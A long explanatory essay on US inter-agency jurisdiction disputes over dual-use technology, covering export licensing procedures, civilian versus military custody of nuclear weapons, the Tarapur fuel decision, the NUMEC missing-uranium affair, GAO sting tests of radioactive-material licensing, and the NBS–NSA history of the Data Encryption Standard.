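# Agency Conflicts over Dual-Use Technology and What They Predict for AI Oversight

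## Why agencies fight over dual-use technology

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses or, in a looser sense, both beneficial and harmful ones. A thermal camera can help a fire crew find people in smoke or help a soldier aim at night. Nuclear reactors, encryption, satellite photographs and genetic engineering are also dual-use, as are frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Governments mostly want the civilian benefits without arming an enemy, so they license exports, restrict some research and keep some knowledge secret. In the United States, several departments share these powers. Their officials have argued since the 1940s over who makes the final decisions, and in 2026 they were arguing over who should test frontier models.

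Agency fights over dual-use technology are turf conflicts, meaning disputes over which agency holds jurisdiction (the legal authority to decide a matter), the budget or the final say. Four kinds of agency tend to be involved. Intelligence agencies collect other countries' secrets, so they care whether a product will make their targets easier or harder to watch. The Defense Department wants to deny adversaries an advantage in war. Law enforcement agencies investigate crime and worry about tools that help suspects hide. Civilian regulators are responsible for safety, technical standards and trade, and exporters complain to them when a licence is slow. These agencies can clash even when none of them is power-hungry or mistaken, because each would be blamed for a different disaster.

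### A term that marks a boundary

American law has no single definition of dual use. For export control, the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, which Congress enacted in 2018, cover items with civilian applications and also "military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications". Under defence procurement law, as reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, a dual-use product is one that can meet both military and nonmilitary requirements. A Pentagon buyer therefore sees an advantage in the same versatility that makes a camera a hazard under export control law.

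The term "dual use" has also served to show which department is responsible for an item. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Dual use exports* (2001), it distinguished the items that the Commerce Department licensed from the weapons and military items that other departments handled. The current rule, *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, keeps some of this distinction. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export licensing office, whose Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover any item that warrants control and that no other agency exclusively controls. Commerce's jurisdiction therefore depends on what other departments already control.

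### What agencies want

Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, found only mixed support for the usual assumption that every agency wants to grow. The economist William Niskanen had given this assumption its standard form in 1971, arguing that officials want pay, reputation and power, and that a bigger budget helps with all of them. Gersen reviewed the research that followed and reports a general consensus that nobody knows what the typical agency is trying to maximise.

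In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agencies value autonomy more than size, an account that fits dual-use disputes better. An agency has autonomy when it has a task of its own, few rivals for that task and few outsiders who can interfere with it. An agency head who values autonomy will fight hard over a small programme central to the agency's work and may turn down a large one that brings rivals. A common example is J. Edgar Hoover's long reluctance to take the FBI into narcotics enforcement.

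Graham Allison and Morton Halperin's *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972) examines how a government arrives at a decision that none of its members would have chosen. It treats policy as the result of bargaining among officials whose posts show them different sides of an issue and give them different amounts of leverage. An official's position on an issue depends largely on the post they hold, which helps to predict who will take which side. Wilson's work is more useful for predicting how hard they will fight.

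Agencies also avoid jurisdiction. Gersen calls this "under-reaching" and gives two examples. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) insisted before the Supreme Court that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases, and lost in 2007. The Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco, then reversed itself. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and the EPA's position was also the president's, so it may not show what the agency's own staff wanted. Still, agencies have a clear incentive to avoid new tasks, which can bring hostile industries, angry legislators and public failure, often with no additional money.

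These views conflict less than they seem to. Agencies protect the work they already have but are selective about taking on more. They will probably fight when another agency's decision threatens work their officials already consider theirs, but won't try to claim a task that is new, expensive and likely to lead to a congressional hearing.

Congress sets up many of these fights by dividing power among agencies. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a study of policymaking between agencies, cites a count by Farhang and Yaver in which the average law gives power to almost three executive agencies. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) calls the result "shared regulatory space" rather than "redundancy" because the agencies rarely duplicate each other's work. On the Mexican border, for instance, park managers, wildlife officials and immigration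 police work the same ground under separate laws with separate purposes. Most dual-use disputes likewise involve agencies with different laws and purposes working in the same area.

Freeman and Rossi collect several explanations for why legislators split authority between agencies. Committees in Congress want the agencies they oversee to get a share. Legislators may also want several kinds of expertise, or want to make lobbying harder by giving lobbyists more than one regulator to win over. The most interesting explanation is a bargaining model, which they illustrate with car emissions but which applies easily to dual-use technology. Suppose the president, the House and the Senate disagree about how to weigh trade against security. If one agency decided alone, some of them would reject Commerce's policy as too lax, and others would reject Defense's as too strict. The only deal available may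 be to give the decision to both agencies and expect them to end up somewhere in the middle, though the model doesn't guarantee that they will.

It may also be that nobody intended the arrangement. Successive Congresses add powers to existing law, and the result may be one that no majority would vote for. It is then hard to undo, because committees, agencies and the industries they serve all have something to lose.

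### Four outcomes for one application

Gersen classifies these arrangements by whether Congress has given authority to one agency or several, and whether that authority covers the whole field or only part of it. Overlap means that two or more agencies have authority over the same activity. A gap is an activity that poses the risk in question but that no agency regulates, either because none has the authority or because the agency that has it does not use it. Gersen's "underlap" refers only to the first case. If we also count arrangements in which several agencies share a decision in a fixed order, a turf conflict can end in four ways.

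Suppose a firm in Oregon applies for a licence to sell two hundred thermal cameras to a mining company abroad, which says it will use them to spot overheating conveyor belts.

If a single agency such as Commerce is in charge, a licensing officer can check the buyer of a camera, find the story plausible and approve the sale in a few weeks. The firm and Congress both know which agency is responsible. But the Defense engineer who would have noticed that the camera fits a rifle sight never sees the file. Merging the two offices would not necessarily solve this problem. Congress combined over forty agencies into the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 2001, and Freeman and Rossi point to disputes over drug and immigration enforcement that continued after the merger. Biber (2012), in a reply to them, treats the choice between combining decisions and dividing them as a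 permanent problem of government.

The next possibility is that one agency leads and others hold vetoes. The lead agency is the one named as responsible for a decision, whether or not others can block it. If a decision requires a second agency's agreement, called concurrence, that agency can veto it. Freeman and Rossi give an example from energy law, where the federal energy commission needs the Secretary of Defense's concurrence before it authorises a liquefied natural gas terminal that would affect military training. If the cameras needed Defense's concurrence, a refusal would end the sale whatever Commerce thought of it, but the exporter's complaints would still go to Commerce as the lead agency.

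Actual export licensing is a softer version of this, with rights of appeal in place of most vetoes. It has an escalation procedure, the fixed steps by which a disagreement between agencies moves up to cabinet officers or the president. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, as it stood in March 2026, the camera application would go like this:

- Commerce has nine days to check the application and refer it to Defense, Energy and State. It may also bring in Justice, whose concerns are encryption and eavesdropping equipment.
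- Those departments have thirty days to recommend approval or denial. One that wants a denial must cite the law and the regulation behind it, and one that stays silent loses its objection.
- If they disagree, the chair of an Operating Committee decides within fourteen days.
- A department that dislikes the answer has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within eleven.
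- It then has five days to appeal to a review board under the Secretary of Commerce, which also has eleven days to vote, and a last five days to go to the president.

The steps add up to ninety days, the limit for the whole process, though time spent investigating the buyer or waiting for a foreign government's assurances doesn't count. Some agencies can still veto certain exports. For example, an exporter sending a satellite abroad for launch needs the Defense Department to approve one security plan and the National Security Agency to approve another.

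Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, says in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* (2021) that about 1% of applications reach it. Of those, 5% to 10% go on to the advisory committee, or five to ten in every ten thousand applications. She was defending the procedure against an amendment that she thought would have let a single agency dominate, so her account may understate the conflict. The low number of appeals could also mean that officials give way early because they know what the other side will refuse. According to Kim, when a sale would plainly help a weapons programme, Commerce votes with the other agencies to deny it, whatever the cost to the exporter. The agencies disagree over buyers and products whose military value is indirect.

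The mining company is that sort of buyer, and here Commerce is likely to raise foreign availability, which means whether a buyer can get an equivalent product from another country. If it can, the case for controlling the product at home is weaker. Kim reasons that if a French firm sells the same camera, a denial hurts the American exporter and helps its competitor, while the buyer gets a camera anyway. Defense can reply that the French model is worse, and the agencies then argue about what counts as equivalent.

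With open overlap, agencies have no agreed order for making decisions. Commerce approves the cameras as civilian goods. A week later, State writes to the firm that it considers them weapon sights and wants a separate application, which it may refuse. In finance, the securities and futures regulators similarly both claimed jurisdiction over futures contracts on securities. Overlap can help because a second reviewer may catch what the first missed, as long as the two do not make the same mistakes. But it can also reduce the effort both agencies make. Gersen describes a model by the political scientist Michael Ting in which duplication helps Congress when the agencies' aims are far from its own, and backfires when their aims are close to its own, because each agency leaves the work to the other.

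When there is a gap in authority, Commerce returns the application because this camera model needs no licence, and State returns it because the camera is not a weapon. Defense has misgivings but issues no licences of its own, so the cameras ship. The result would be the same if Commerce had authority and approved every camera without reviewing it.

Gaps and overlaps in agency authority often occur together. Before the reforms of 2010, Freeman and Rossi note, critics faulted American financial regulation both for duplication and for leaving some institutions without a regulator. Gersen links the two problems, because a law that leaves it unclear whether two agencies have authority may leave it just as unclear whether either does. Congress might even leave a boundary vague on purpose, he adds, so that agencies build up expertise in the hope of winning jurisdiction, but this works only if they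 want it.

### The tools that settle jurisdiction

The strongest tool is a statute, and small differences in its wording can matter a great deal. Freeman and Rossi rank provisions for involving other agencies by how much they constrain the agency making the decision. Under the pesticide law, the EPA may consult other departments about registering a product. Before it issues regulations under the same law, it must ask two of them for their views and publish a reply if they respond in time. When the energy commission licenses a dam, it must adopt other agencies' recommendations unless it finds that they conflict with its legal duties. The most constraining provision is concurrence, which requires another agency's agreement. But a provision can be stronger in practice than its formal label suggests. Wildlife agencies only give opinions on federal projects that might harm endangered species,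 yet an agency that ignores them risks penalties and defeat in court, so the opinion can work as a veto.

A president can use an executive order to direct how agencies exercise the powers Congress has given them. President Clinton set up the export appeals ladder this way in December 1995. A later president can revise such an order, but cannot carry out a large reorganisation without Congress.

Agencies can also divide responsibility themselves through a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that resembles a contract but that courts generally will not enforce. These agreements depend on goodwill, since an unhappy signatory can defeat one by not cooperating. In 2006 nine federal agencies signed one to speed up permits for power lines on federal land, with the Energy Department in the lead. Applicants still had to go from agency to agency, and in 2009 the agencies negotiated a new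 agreement with different leads.

Control lists divide authority between departments, so placing an item on one is not a purely technical decision. The Arms Export Control Act, as reproduced by TRAC (a data service at Syracuse University), authorises the president to designate which items count as defence articles. Those items make up the United States Munitions List, and the State Department licenses their export. Commerce keeps a separate list for dual-use goods. Moving the Oregon firm's camera from one list to the other would change which department decides and the standards it applies, without a vote in Congress. Agencies can still disagree after an item is listed, because many entries on Commerce's list are controlled for several reasons, as a further Bureau of Industry and Security rule on overlapping policies explains. A single item may raise national security, missile and nuclear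 concerns, and different departments care about each.

Congress can also reward or punish agencies through their budgets and staffing, as Gersen notes. In practice, an agency with full legal authority but no staff to read applications leaves a gap in oversight.

Secrecy classification is the least visible of these tools. Officials who classify a fact limit which of their colleagues can use it, because access requires a clearance and a need to know. The intelligence agencies have little formal power in export licensing. According to Kim, their officers may attend the committee's meetings but cannot vote or make recommendations. But if one of these agencies reported that the mining company's owner also supplies an army, and could not say how it knew, a Commerce official with a folder of conveyor-belt surveys would have little to answer with. The firm in Oregon might never hear of the report,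 because Commerce has to explain a denial only as far as national security and foreign policy allow.

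## Nuclear weapons and nuclear materials: military, civilian and shared control

At the end of the Second World War, the US Army controlled nearly everything to do with atomic energy through the Manhattan Project, its programme to build the first bombs. The project, led by General Leslie Groves, held the laboratories, factories, uranium and the few finished weapons. Congress had to decide who should take over in peacetime. The same materials might fuel power stations or bombs. Many of the scientists objected to military control of research, while officers who had run the project did not want civilians to keep the bombs.

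### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The War Department favoured the May-Johnson bill of autumn 1945, which would have created a part-time board and a full-time administrator and deputy, and allowed serving officers to fill any of these posts. Many scientists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, opposed the bill. They wanted to exchange research freely again now that the war was over, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant there. President Truman withdrew his support for the bill in late 1945.

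Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a replacement bill on 20 December 1945, after daily hearings in a special committee he chaired. It would put five full-time civilians in charge of atomic energy. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development, Groves thought the bill's security provisions were weak and the military presence too small. He also objected to civilians having custody of the bombs, and to the posts being full-time, because he expected part-time posts to attract more eminent people. The Senate passed the bill anyway on 1 June 1946, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

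In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress declared that atomic energy should raise living standards, strengthen competition and promote world peace, subject to the "paramount objective" of defence. It assigned both the civilian and military work to the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which would develop, manufacture and keep the weapons. The AEC also took ownership of everything the Manhattan Project had made. The source for these details, and the main source for what follows, is the formerly secret *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

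The military kept some influence inside the AEC. An officer had to head its division of military application, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg added a Military Liaison Committee through which the services could follow the AEC's work and raise objections. The AEC did not need the committee's agreement to act, but the committee had an early form of escalation procedure. If it thought an AEC decision harmed defence, it could take the matter to the service secretaries, either of whom could take it to the president.

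Section 6 of the Act turned out to matter more than any of this because it allowed the president to direct the AEC "from time to time" to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Congress had given custody to civilians, but a president could transfer it to the military without asking Congress again.

### Who kept the bombs

The AEC took over the stockpile in the last weeks of 1946. In April 1947 Truman was shocked to learn from David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, that the country had only about thirteen bombs, none of them assembled. Lilienthal had left the number blank in the written report and gave it to Truman in person.

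In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the liaison committee, asked Lilienthal for "actual custody of the completed weapons". The committee used "custody" to mean keeping account of the weapons, guarding, inspecting and repairing them, providing them for training and letting scientists study them. Lilienthal replied that only the president could change the arrangement. He also doubted that the services could rely on weapons they had no experience of maintaining.

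Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, made the technical case for the AEC, arguing that the bombs were complicated and that skilled people who inspected them in storage also found ways to improve them. General Kenneth Nichols, formerly Groves's assistant, argued for the services that the chain of command should run unbroken from the president to the unit that would fight, and that the men who would use a bomb in battle needed experience handling and repairing it. Donald Carpenter, a former arms company executive who had replaced Brereton, proposed a compromise in which the military would do everything except the scientific study of stored weapons, and the AEC would have access for that. Lilienthal refused in June 1948, conceding only that the AEC could not keep custody of weapons at overseas bases.

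The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin that same month. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe, but their bombs stayed in the United States. On 21 July James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, asked Truman to transfer the stockpile. Truman refused. Three days later he announced that custody was "the proper function of the civil authorities". In a letter to Forrestal he gave further reasons, including the tie between custody and weapons research and the efficiency of the existing system. Forrestal understood that Truman might reconsider after the autumn election. If so, the refusal was partly a matter of timing, though the evidence for that is Forrestal's own account.

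After 1948 the AEC had legal custody, but soldiers did more and more of the work. One permanent storage site, Baker, had eleven AEC employees and about five hundred military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons under AEC supervision. The AEC had no staff to replace them. Bradbury's technical argument, which had been a good one in 1948, no longer applied by 1950.

The first operational transfers came in 1950, with the Korean War. Bombs of that period consisted of a large assembly of explosives and casing, and a small nuclear capsule that the crew inserted later. The two could be separated, which allowed a compromise. Truman let the services store the large assemblies in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the AEC kept the capsules in the United States, ready to be flown out.

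In 1951 the military received capsules as well. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, called the White House after learning that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had asked the president for a small number of nuclear weapons. Truman had already decided to agree when he met Dean on 6 April, and the weapons reached Guam in late June. One AEC commissioner was already calling civilian custody "an empty concept". But that spring the Joint Chiefs rejected as "untimely" a joint proposal by the AEC and the liaison committee to send enough capsules overseas to match all the assemblies there.

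In September 1952 Truman approved a general rule that gave the Defense Department custody of all weapons abroad and as many at home as military readiness required, and left the rest with the AEC. Eisenhower then sent out capsules to match the assemblies at bases and on ships where the United States could make that decision alone. In *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a study for the Pentagon, Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) describe early civilian custody as "rigidly defended" and then relaxed "with surprising speed". They attribute the change to operational needs and the growing Soviet threat.

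Hydrogen bombs briefly revived the AEC's role. In August 1955 Eisenhower decided that weapons of more than 600 kilotons, about forty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, would stay in AEC custody even at military bases. The AEC therefore had to post civilian custodians at bomber bases and on ships. The services complained that this slowed them down, and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson pointed out that a civilian aboard an ammunition ship could reveal to a spy what the ship was carrying. So in 1956 the AEC began appointing military commanders as its custodians, which made its custody close to a formality.

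A practice alert in June 1955 had also exposed delays in the procedure for handing over weapons in an emergency. Under a 1956 agreement, all finished weapons would pass to the military automatically, without a specific decision by the president, once certain senior commanders declared a defence emergency. Eisenhower authorised in advance the use of nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. In 1960 the two agencies tightened the transfer rule so that the Joint Chiefs or someone above them had to order the transfer.

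The stockpile had meanwhile grown from thirteen weapons in 1947 to more than twelve thousand in 1959. In February 1959 Eisenhower also gave the Defense Department custody of the large bombs at its bases, which left the department with about 82% of the stockpile. By 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission was due to keep only about 1,800 weapons, roughly 6% of the total, and it stored them at sites run by the military. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving them up, which would save $293,000 a year and eliminate 36 jobs that duplicated military ones. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967. The political scientist Scott Sagan later argued that duplicate guards can make a site less secure.

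The Pentagon's custody history describes the outcome as "amicable harmony", which may reflect the fact that the military won. Its account of the causes is still fairly convincing, because the documents it quotes show the same pattern each time. A crisis or a new weapon made delay look dangerous, military staff were already doing most of the work, and a president could act on his own authority. The military lost the argument over principle in 1948, then won a series of smaller disputes about particular bombs in particular places. The AEC kept responsibility for designing and manufacturing weapons, which is still civilian work.

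### The AEC as promoter and regulator

The AEC's other difficulty was with industry. In 1954 Congress rewrote the Act so that private companies could build and run reactors under AEC licences. The AEC was supposed to help this industry grow. It funded research, supplied the uranium and gave many of the firms contracts. It also had to regulate them, and GAO's *Improvements Needed in the Program for the Protection of Special Nuclear Material* spells out one of the duties involved. The AEC had to write rules to protect bomb-usable material against loss or diversion, the trade's term for secretly moving material to another use. (GAO was then the General Accounting Office and is now the Government Accountability Office. It audits federal agencies for Congress.)

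The duties of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could conflict. An AEC inspector who shut down a fuel plant over its bookkeeping would delay fuel that another part of the AEC had ordered. Other agencies might not hear about the disagreement, and the commissioners who settled it would be responsible for both the industry's growth and its safety.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and divided its functions between new regulatory and research bodies, according to EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons production. In 1977 the latter became part of the new Department of Energy, which now also tests AI models for nuclear risks. The split put the people responsible for promoting nuclear energy and those responsible for restraining it in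 different agencies, so outsiders could watch them disagree, but the conflict between the two goals remained.

### A refusal that did not hold: Tarapur, 1980

One such disagreement concerned the Tarapur power station near Bombay, which ran on American fuel. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Congress passed in 1978, a country without nuclear weapons could receive American reactor fuel after a grace period only if it accepted "full-scope safeguards", meaning international inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities, and India refused to accept them.

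The NRC was considering two applications to send India a total of about 39.7 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, along with several for spare parts. The State Department recommended approval. It argued that the fuel applications fell within the grace period because the exporter had filed them before 10 September 1979 and reasonably planned the first shipments before 10 March 1980. The commissioners rejected this reading in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1980), writing that it would let an application wait for years while the executive branch decided and still escape the new rule. On 16 May they voted 4–0 that they could not make the findings the law required. A fifth commissioner was absent but would have voted with them.

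The chairman, John Ahearne, had voted for an earlier shipment in March 1979, when he thought India's government was turning away from nuclear weapons. Since then Indira Gandhi had returned to power and had not ruled out further "peaceful" nuclear explosions.

The NRC's refusal sent the decision to the president. He could authorise the export if he found that withholding it would seriously harm American non-proliferation goals or endanger security. Congress could then block the export only if both chambers voted to do so. The commissioners added that their order was not a recommendation "one way or the other". Victor Gilinsky, one of the four, was more critical in a separate opinion, noting that a week before the vote the State Department had already announced that the president was prepared to approve the export if the NRC did not. He also noted that India had enough fuel to run the reactors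 until early 1983.

Carter (1980), in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, told Congress on 19 June that he was authorising the shipments. He and Gilinsky drew opposite conclusions from India's warning that, if the fuel stopped, it would consider itself free to reprocess the 200 tons of American-supplied fuel it already held. Gilinsky saw this fuel, with more than a ton of plutonium in it, as a "hostage", and India's position as a reason the export failed the legal test. Carter wanted to avoid giving India an excuse to say that the United States had broken the agreement. He also wanted better relations with India after the revolution in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, a consideration outside the NRC's remit.

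The House voted 298 to 98 against the export on 18 September. Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, and six days later the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let the export stand, according to an *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian at the State Department. The shipment went ahead even though 344 of the 490 members of Congress who voted had opposed it.

So the NRC's power was much weaker than the veto that concurrence gives an agency. But its refusal forced President Carter to make the decision in his own name, publish his reasons and use political capital in an election year. He also felt obliged to insist that his order set no precedent for waiving full-scope safeguards. He might have avoided all of this if the State Department had made the decision alone. Congress's part of the procedure was less durable. Carter had doubted that the Constitution allowed Congress to overturn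 his decisions by a vote he could not veto, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes.

### Missing uranium in Apollo, Pennsylvania

Every agency in the Tarapur case knew which part of the decision was its own, but responsibility was much less clear when bomb-grade uranium went missing from a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) ran the plant, which made reactor fuel, some of it for the Navy, from highly enriched uranium leased from the AEC.

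In 1965 an AEC inventory found that uranium was missing from NUMEC's plant. Roger Mattson gives the figures in *The NUMEC Affair*, an introduction to declassified documents on the case. By early 1966 the AEC had found that 178 kilograms of uranium-235 were missing since the plant opened. It attributed about 84 kilograms to known losses, such as processing waste, but could not explain the other 93.8. NUMEC paid for the missing material and maintained that further processing losses explained it. The total rose to 269 kilograms within three years and stood at more than 330 after a later owner dismantled the plant. Most of that went missing while NUMEC ran the plant.

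The suspicion was that somebody had sent the uranium to Israel for its nuclear weapons programme. Zalman Shapiro, the chemist who founded and ran NUMEC, had business and personal ties to Israeli officials, including some whom American agencies linked to Israeli intelligence. The government investigated him for years but never charged him.

The AEC knew the size of the loss and that its own accounts could not rule out theft. Its staff told the commissioners in February 1966 that the accounting system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might miss a deliberate, systematic diversion. Firms paid for any uranium they lost, which was sensible for a lease but did little to guard bomb material. The staff advised the commissioners to tell Congress's atomic energy committee that they had no evidence or suspicion of a diversion, though they could not say unequivocally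 that none had happened. On the same day, Seaborg wrote to the committee that an FBI inquiry was not warranted. Mattson finds no sign that either the AEC or the FBI had looked for evidence of theft at the time.

At the AEC's request, the FBI interviewed Shapiro that June about whether he should have registered as an agent of a foreign government, but did not ask about the missing uranium. In 1968 an employee told the FBI how someone could have hidden uranium in food irradiators bound for Israel. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover halted the investigation in 1969 and asked the AEC what it planned to do about Shapiro's security clearance. According to GAO's 1978 report on the affair, as quoted in The Muslim Observer's *Decades of Spying*, the FBI did not focus on a possible diversion until May 1976, nearly eleven years after the loss was discovered.

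The CIA had the most suggestive evidence but no authority to investigate a company in Pennsylvania. In April 1968 its director, Richard Helms, asked the Attorney General for a discreet inquiry into Shapiro. Mattson presumes that Helms did so because environmental samples from near Dimona, the Israeli nuclear complex, contained traces of unusually enriched uranium. Seaborg wrote in his diary ten years later that the CIA had traced such uranium to a plant in Portsmouth, Ohio. Portsmouth's output of that kind went into naval fuel of the sort NUMEC made. Declassified papers suggest that the CIA did not give the FBI and the NRC everything it had. After a CIA official briefed the NRC on the case, the NRC expressed concerns that led the Attorney General to open a criminal investigation in 1976.

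It remains uncertain whether anyone stole the uranium. Mattson considers the evidence "strong but not incontrovertible". He and Gilinsky, both former NRC officials, have argued that the uranium ended up in Israel. But the CIA has never released its operational records or named the laboratory that analysed the samples, so outsiders can't check its central claim. FBI agents told GAO they had circumstantial information but no substantive proof. According to papers described by Courthouse News, the FBI had considered a simpler explanation, that NUMEC's "primitive" working conditions accounted for the losses.

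GAO tried to determine whether nuclear material had been diverted in the NUMEC affair in a secret 1978 report for Congress, *Nuclear Diversion in the U.S.? 13 Years of Contradiction and Confusion*. The Department of Energy and the NRC cooperated, but the CIA and FBI "continually denied" documents to GAO, according to extracts in the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010). GAO concluded that it could not say whether a diversion had happened.

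GAO (1979) explained the refusals in a letter to Congressman John Dingell, who had requested the report. The CIA had stopped supplying information after a newspaper article about the case. The Attorney General had declined because the FBI's investigation was still open. GAO thought neither agency had a general legal right to refuse, but it had no power to compel them.

The agencies then classified GAO's findings. In June 1978 an FBI official had "no objections" to the report, and in August the Justice Department's criminal division found nothing classified in it. But by the end of October both the CIA and the FBI had insisted that the whole document remain secret to protect intelligence sources and methods. Although large parts of it came from the Department of Energy, which had not classified them, the executive order then in force allowed an agency with classification powers to classify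 information that another agency had produced.

The gap in oversight at NUMEC arose even though the AEC had clear authority over the uranium and the FBI had authority over theft. Neither agency used its authority in time. The AEC also had reasons not to investigate too closely, since a proven theft would have discredited both its safeguards and the industry it was promoting, though no document shows that this was its motive.

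### Buying radioactive material with forged papers

The NRC also inherited control of smaller amounts of radioactive material. Hospitals treat cancer with it, and companies use it to sterilise equipment or measure soil. A terrorist could pack it around conventional explosives to make a "dirty bomb", which spreads contamination without a nuclear explosion. Regulators sort quantities into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. The NRC issues some licences to buy and hold this material, and others come from "Agreement States", to which the NRC has passed this power. GAO investigators have tested the system three times by posing as customers.

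In 2007, undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office obtained a genuine Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licence for a sham company in 28 days. They altered the licence to remove its quantity limit, and suppliers agreed to sell them 45 gauges containing radioactive material. The NRC then tightened its checks on new applicants.

For GAO's 2016 report *Nuclear Security*, investigators set up three fictitious companies and applied for category 3 licences. They rented space but did nothing to make it look like a working business, and regulators turned two of the companies down. The third got a licence after an official accepted the investigators' assurances without examining key parts of their story, according to Exchange Monitor. The investigators then used the licence to get sellers to commit to supplying several category 3 quantities that added up to category 2. The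 government's tracking and verification systems covered categories 1 and 2, so nobody was in a position to notice one small buyer ordering from several sellers. The NRC also did not specifically require sellers to check a category 3 licence with the regulator.

In the most recent test, the investigators forged licences instead of applying for them. From 2020 they set up five shell companies with websites, in four Agreement States. They found pictures of real licences online and altered them to cover category 3 quantities, as the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *GAO finds vulnerabilities in security of Radioactive Materials* (2022) describes. Two American vendors sold them the material, and GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) includes a photograph of a delivery. Larger quantities would have triggered stricter checks. GAO urged the NRC to immediately require sellers to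 verify category 3 licences, and to add security features to the licences.

These tests involved only a handful of companies, so they can't show how often a forged licence would work. They do show that one could work, and that the improvements after each test left another way to obtain the material. The 2007 test exposed weak screening of applicants. By 2022, a buyer could avoid screening altogether because the seller had only a paper licence to rely on.

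The NRC did not dispute that someone could forge a licence. GAO had asked for an immediate requirement, but the NRC replied by pointing to a December 2021 decision to write a rule on how sellers must verify licences (NRC, 2023). That decision came more than five years after GAO had reported the problem. A new rule takes years to write, and the NRC also had to work with the Agreement States, which would share enforcement.

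The delay reflects a disagreement between GAO and the NRC about which harms to count. Physics Today's *Government sting acquires dirty bomb materials* (2022) reported GAO's warning that year that a dirty bomb made from such material could cause hundreds of deaths and billions of dollars in damage. In October 2024 the NRC told The Washington Times (2024) that it still assessed the risk mainly by "prompt fatalities" and other direct effects of high radiation doses. A small source looks fairly harmless by that measure, which largely excludes the evacuation and cleanup a city might face, and the NRC considered its existing rules adequate for every category. The two agencies had not resolved this by late 2024, and it is uncertain whether a verification rule for category 3 sources was in force in 2025 or 2026.

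## Civilian encryption standards: the standards bureau and the NSA

Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), part of the Commerce Department, had legal authority to set standards for civilian computers but almost nobody who could tell a good cipher from a bad one. Its position resembled that of the AEC, which by 1950 had legal custody of bombs that soldiers mostly looked after. The experts on ciphers worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own secrets. Those two jobs are hard to reconcile in a public standard, because a cipher that protects an American bank will protect a foreign ministry just as well.

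### The Data Encryption Standard

Under the Brooks Act of 1965, NBS recommended technical standards for federal computers. In 1973 it started a computer security programme and asked the public for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. It received nothing usable and asked again in 1974. IBM then offered a design based on a cipher it had already developed. NBS could not test the design properly, so it turned to the NSA, whose experts studied it and discussed changes with IBM. NBS published the result for comment in 1975 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

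DES spread widely in banking, although no company had to use it. Businesses often take a federal standard as an official endorsement, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES.

IBM's original cipher had a 128-bit key (each bit is a 0 or a 1), while the DES key had 56 bits. An attacker can find a key by trying every possibility, a method called brute-force search. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 72 million billion. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two of the first academic cryptographers, described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It would try every DES key in about twenty hours and find the right one in ten hours on average. The same machine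 would need roughly ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

Diffie and Hellman estimated that their machine would cost $20 million, which an intelligence agency could afford. NBS disputed the estimate. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, settled the dispute by building, for under $250,000, a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours.

A declassified internal NSA history records that the agency pressed IBM for a 48-bit key and compromised on 56 bits. A review led by Representative Jack Brooks concluded that IBM had made the design changes freely. Both accounts may be right, since IBM could freely agree to something the government wanted.

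The NSA also suggested changes to the tables DES uses to replace one short string of bits with another. The reasons for the tables' design stayed secret, and critics suspected a hidden weakness. In 1990 two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the encrypted versions. If some differences appear more often than they would by chance, they reveal information about the key. DES resisted this attack surprisingly well, and small changes to its tables would have made it much weaker.

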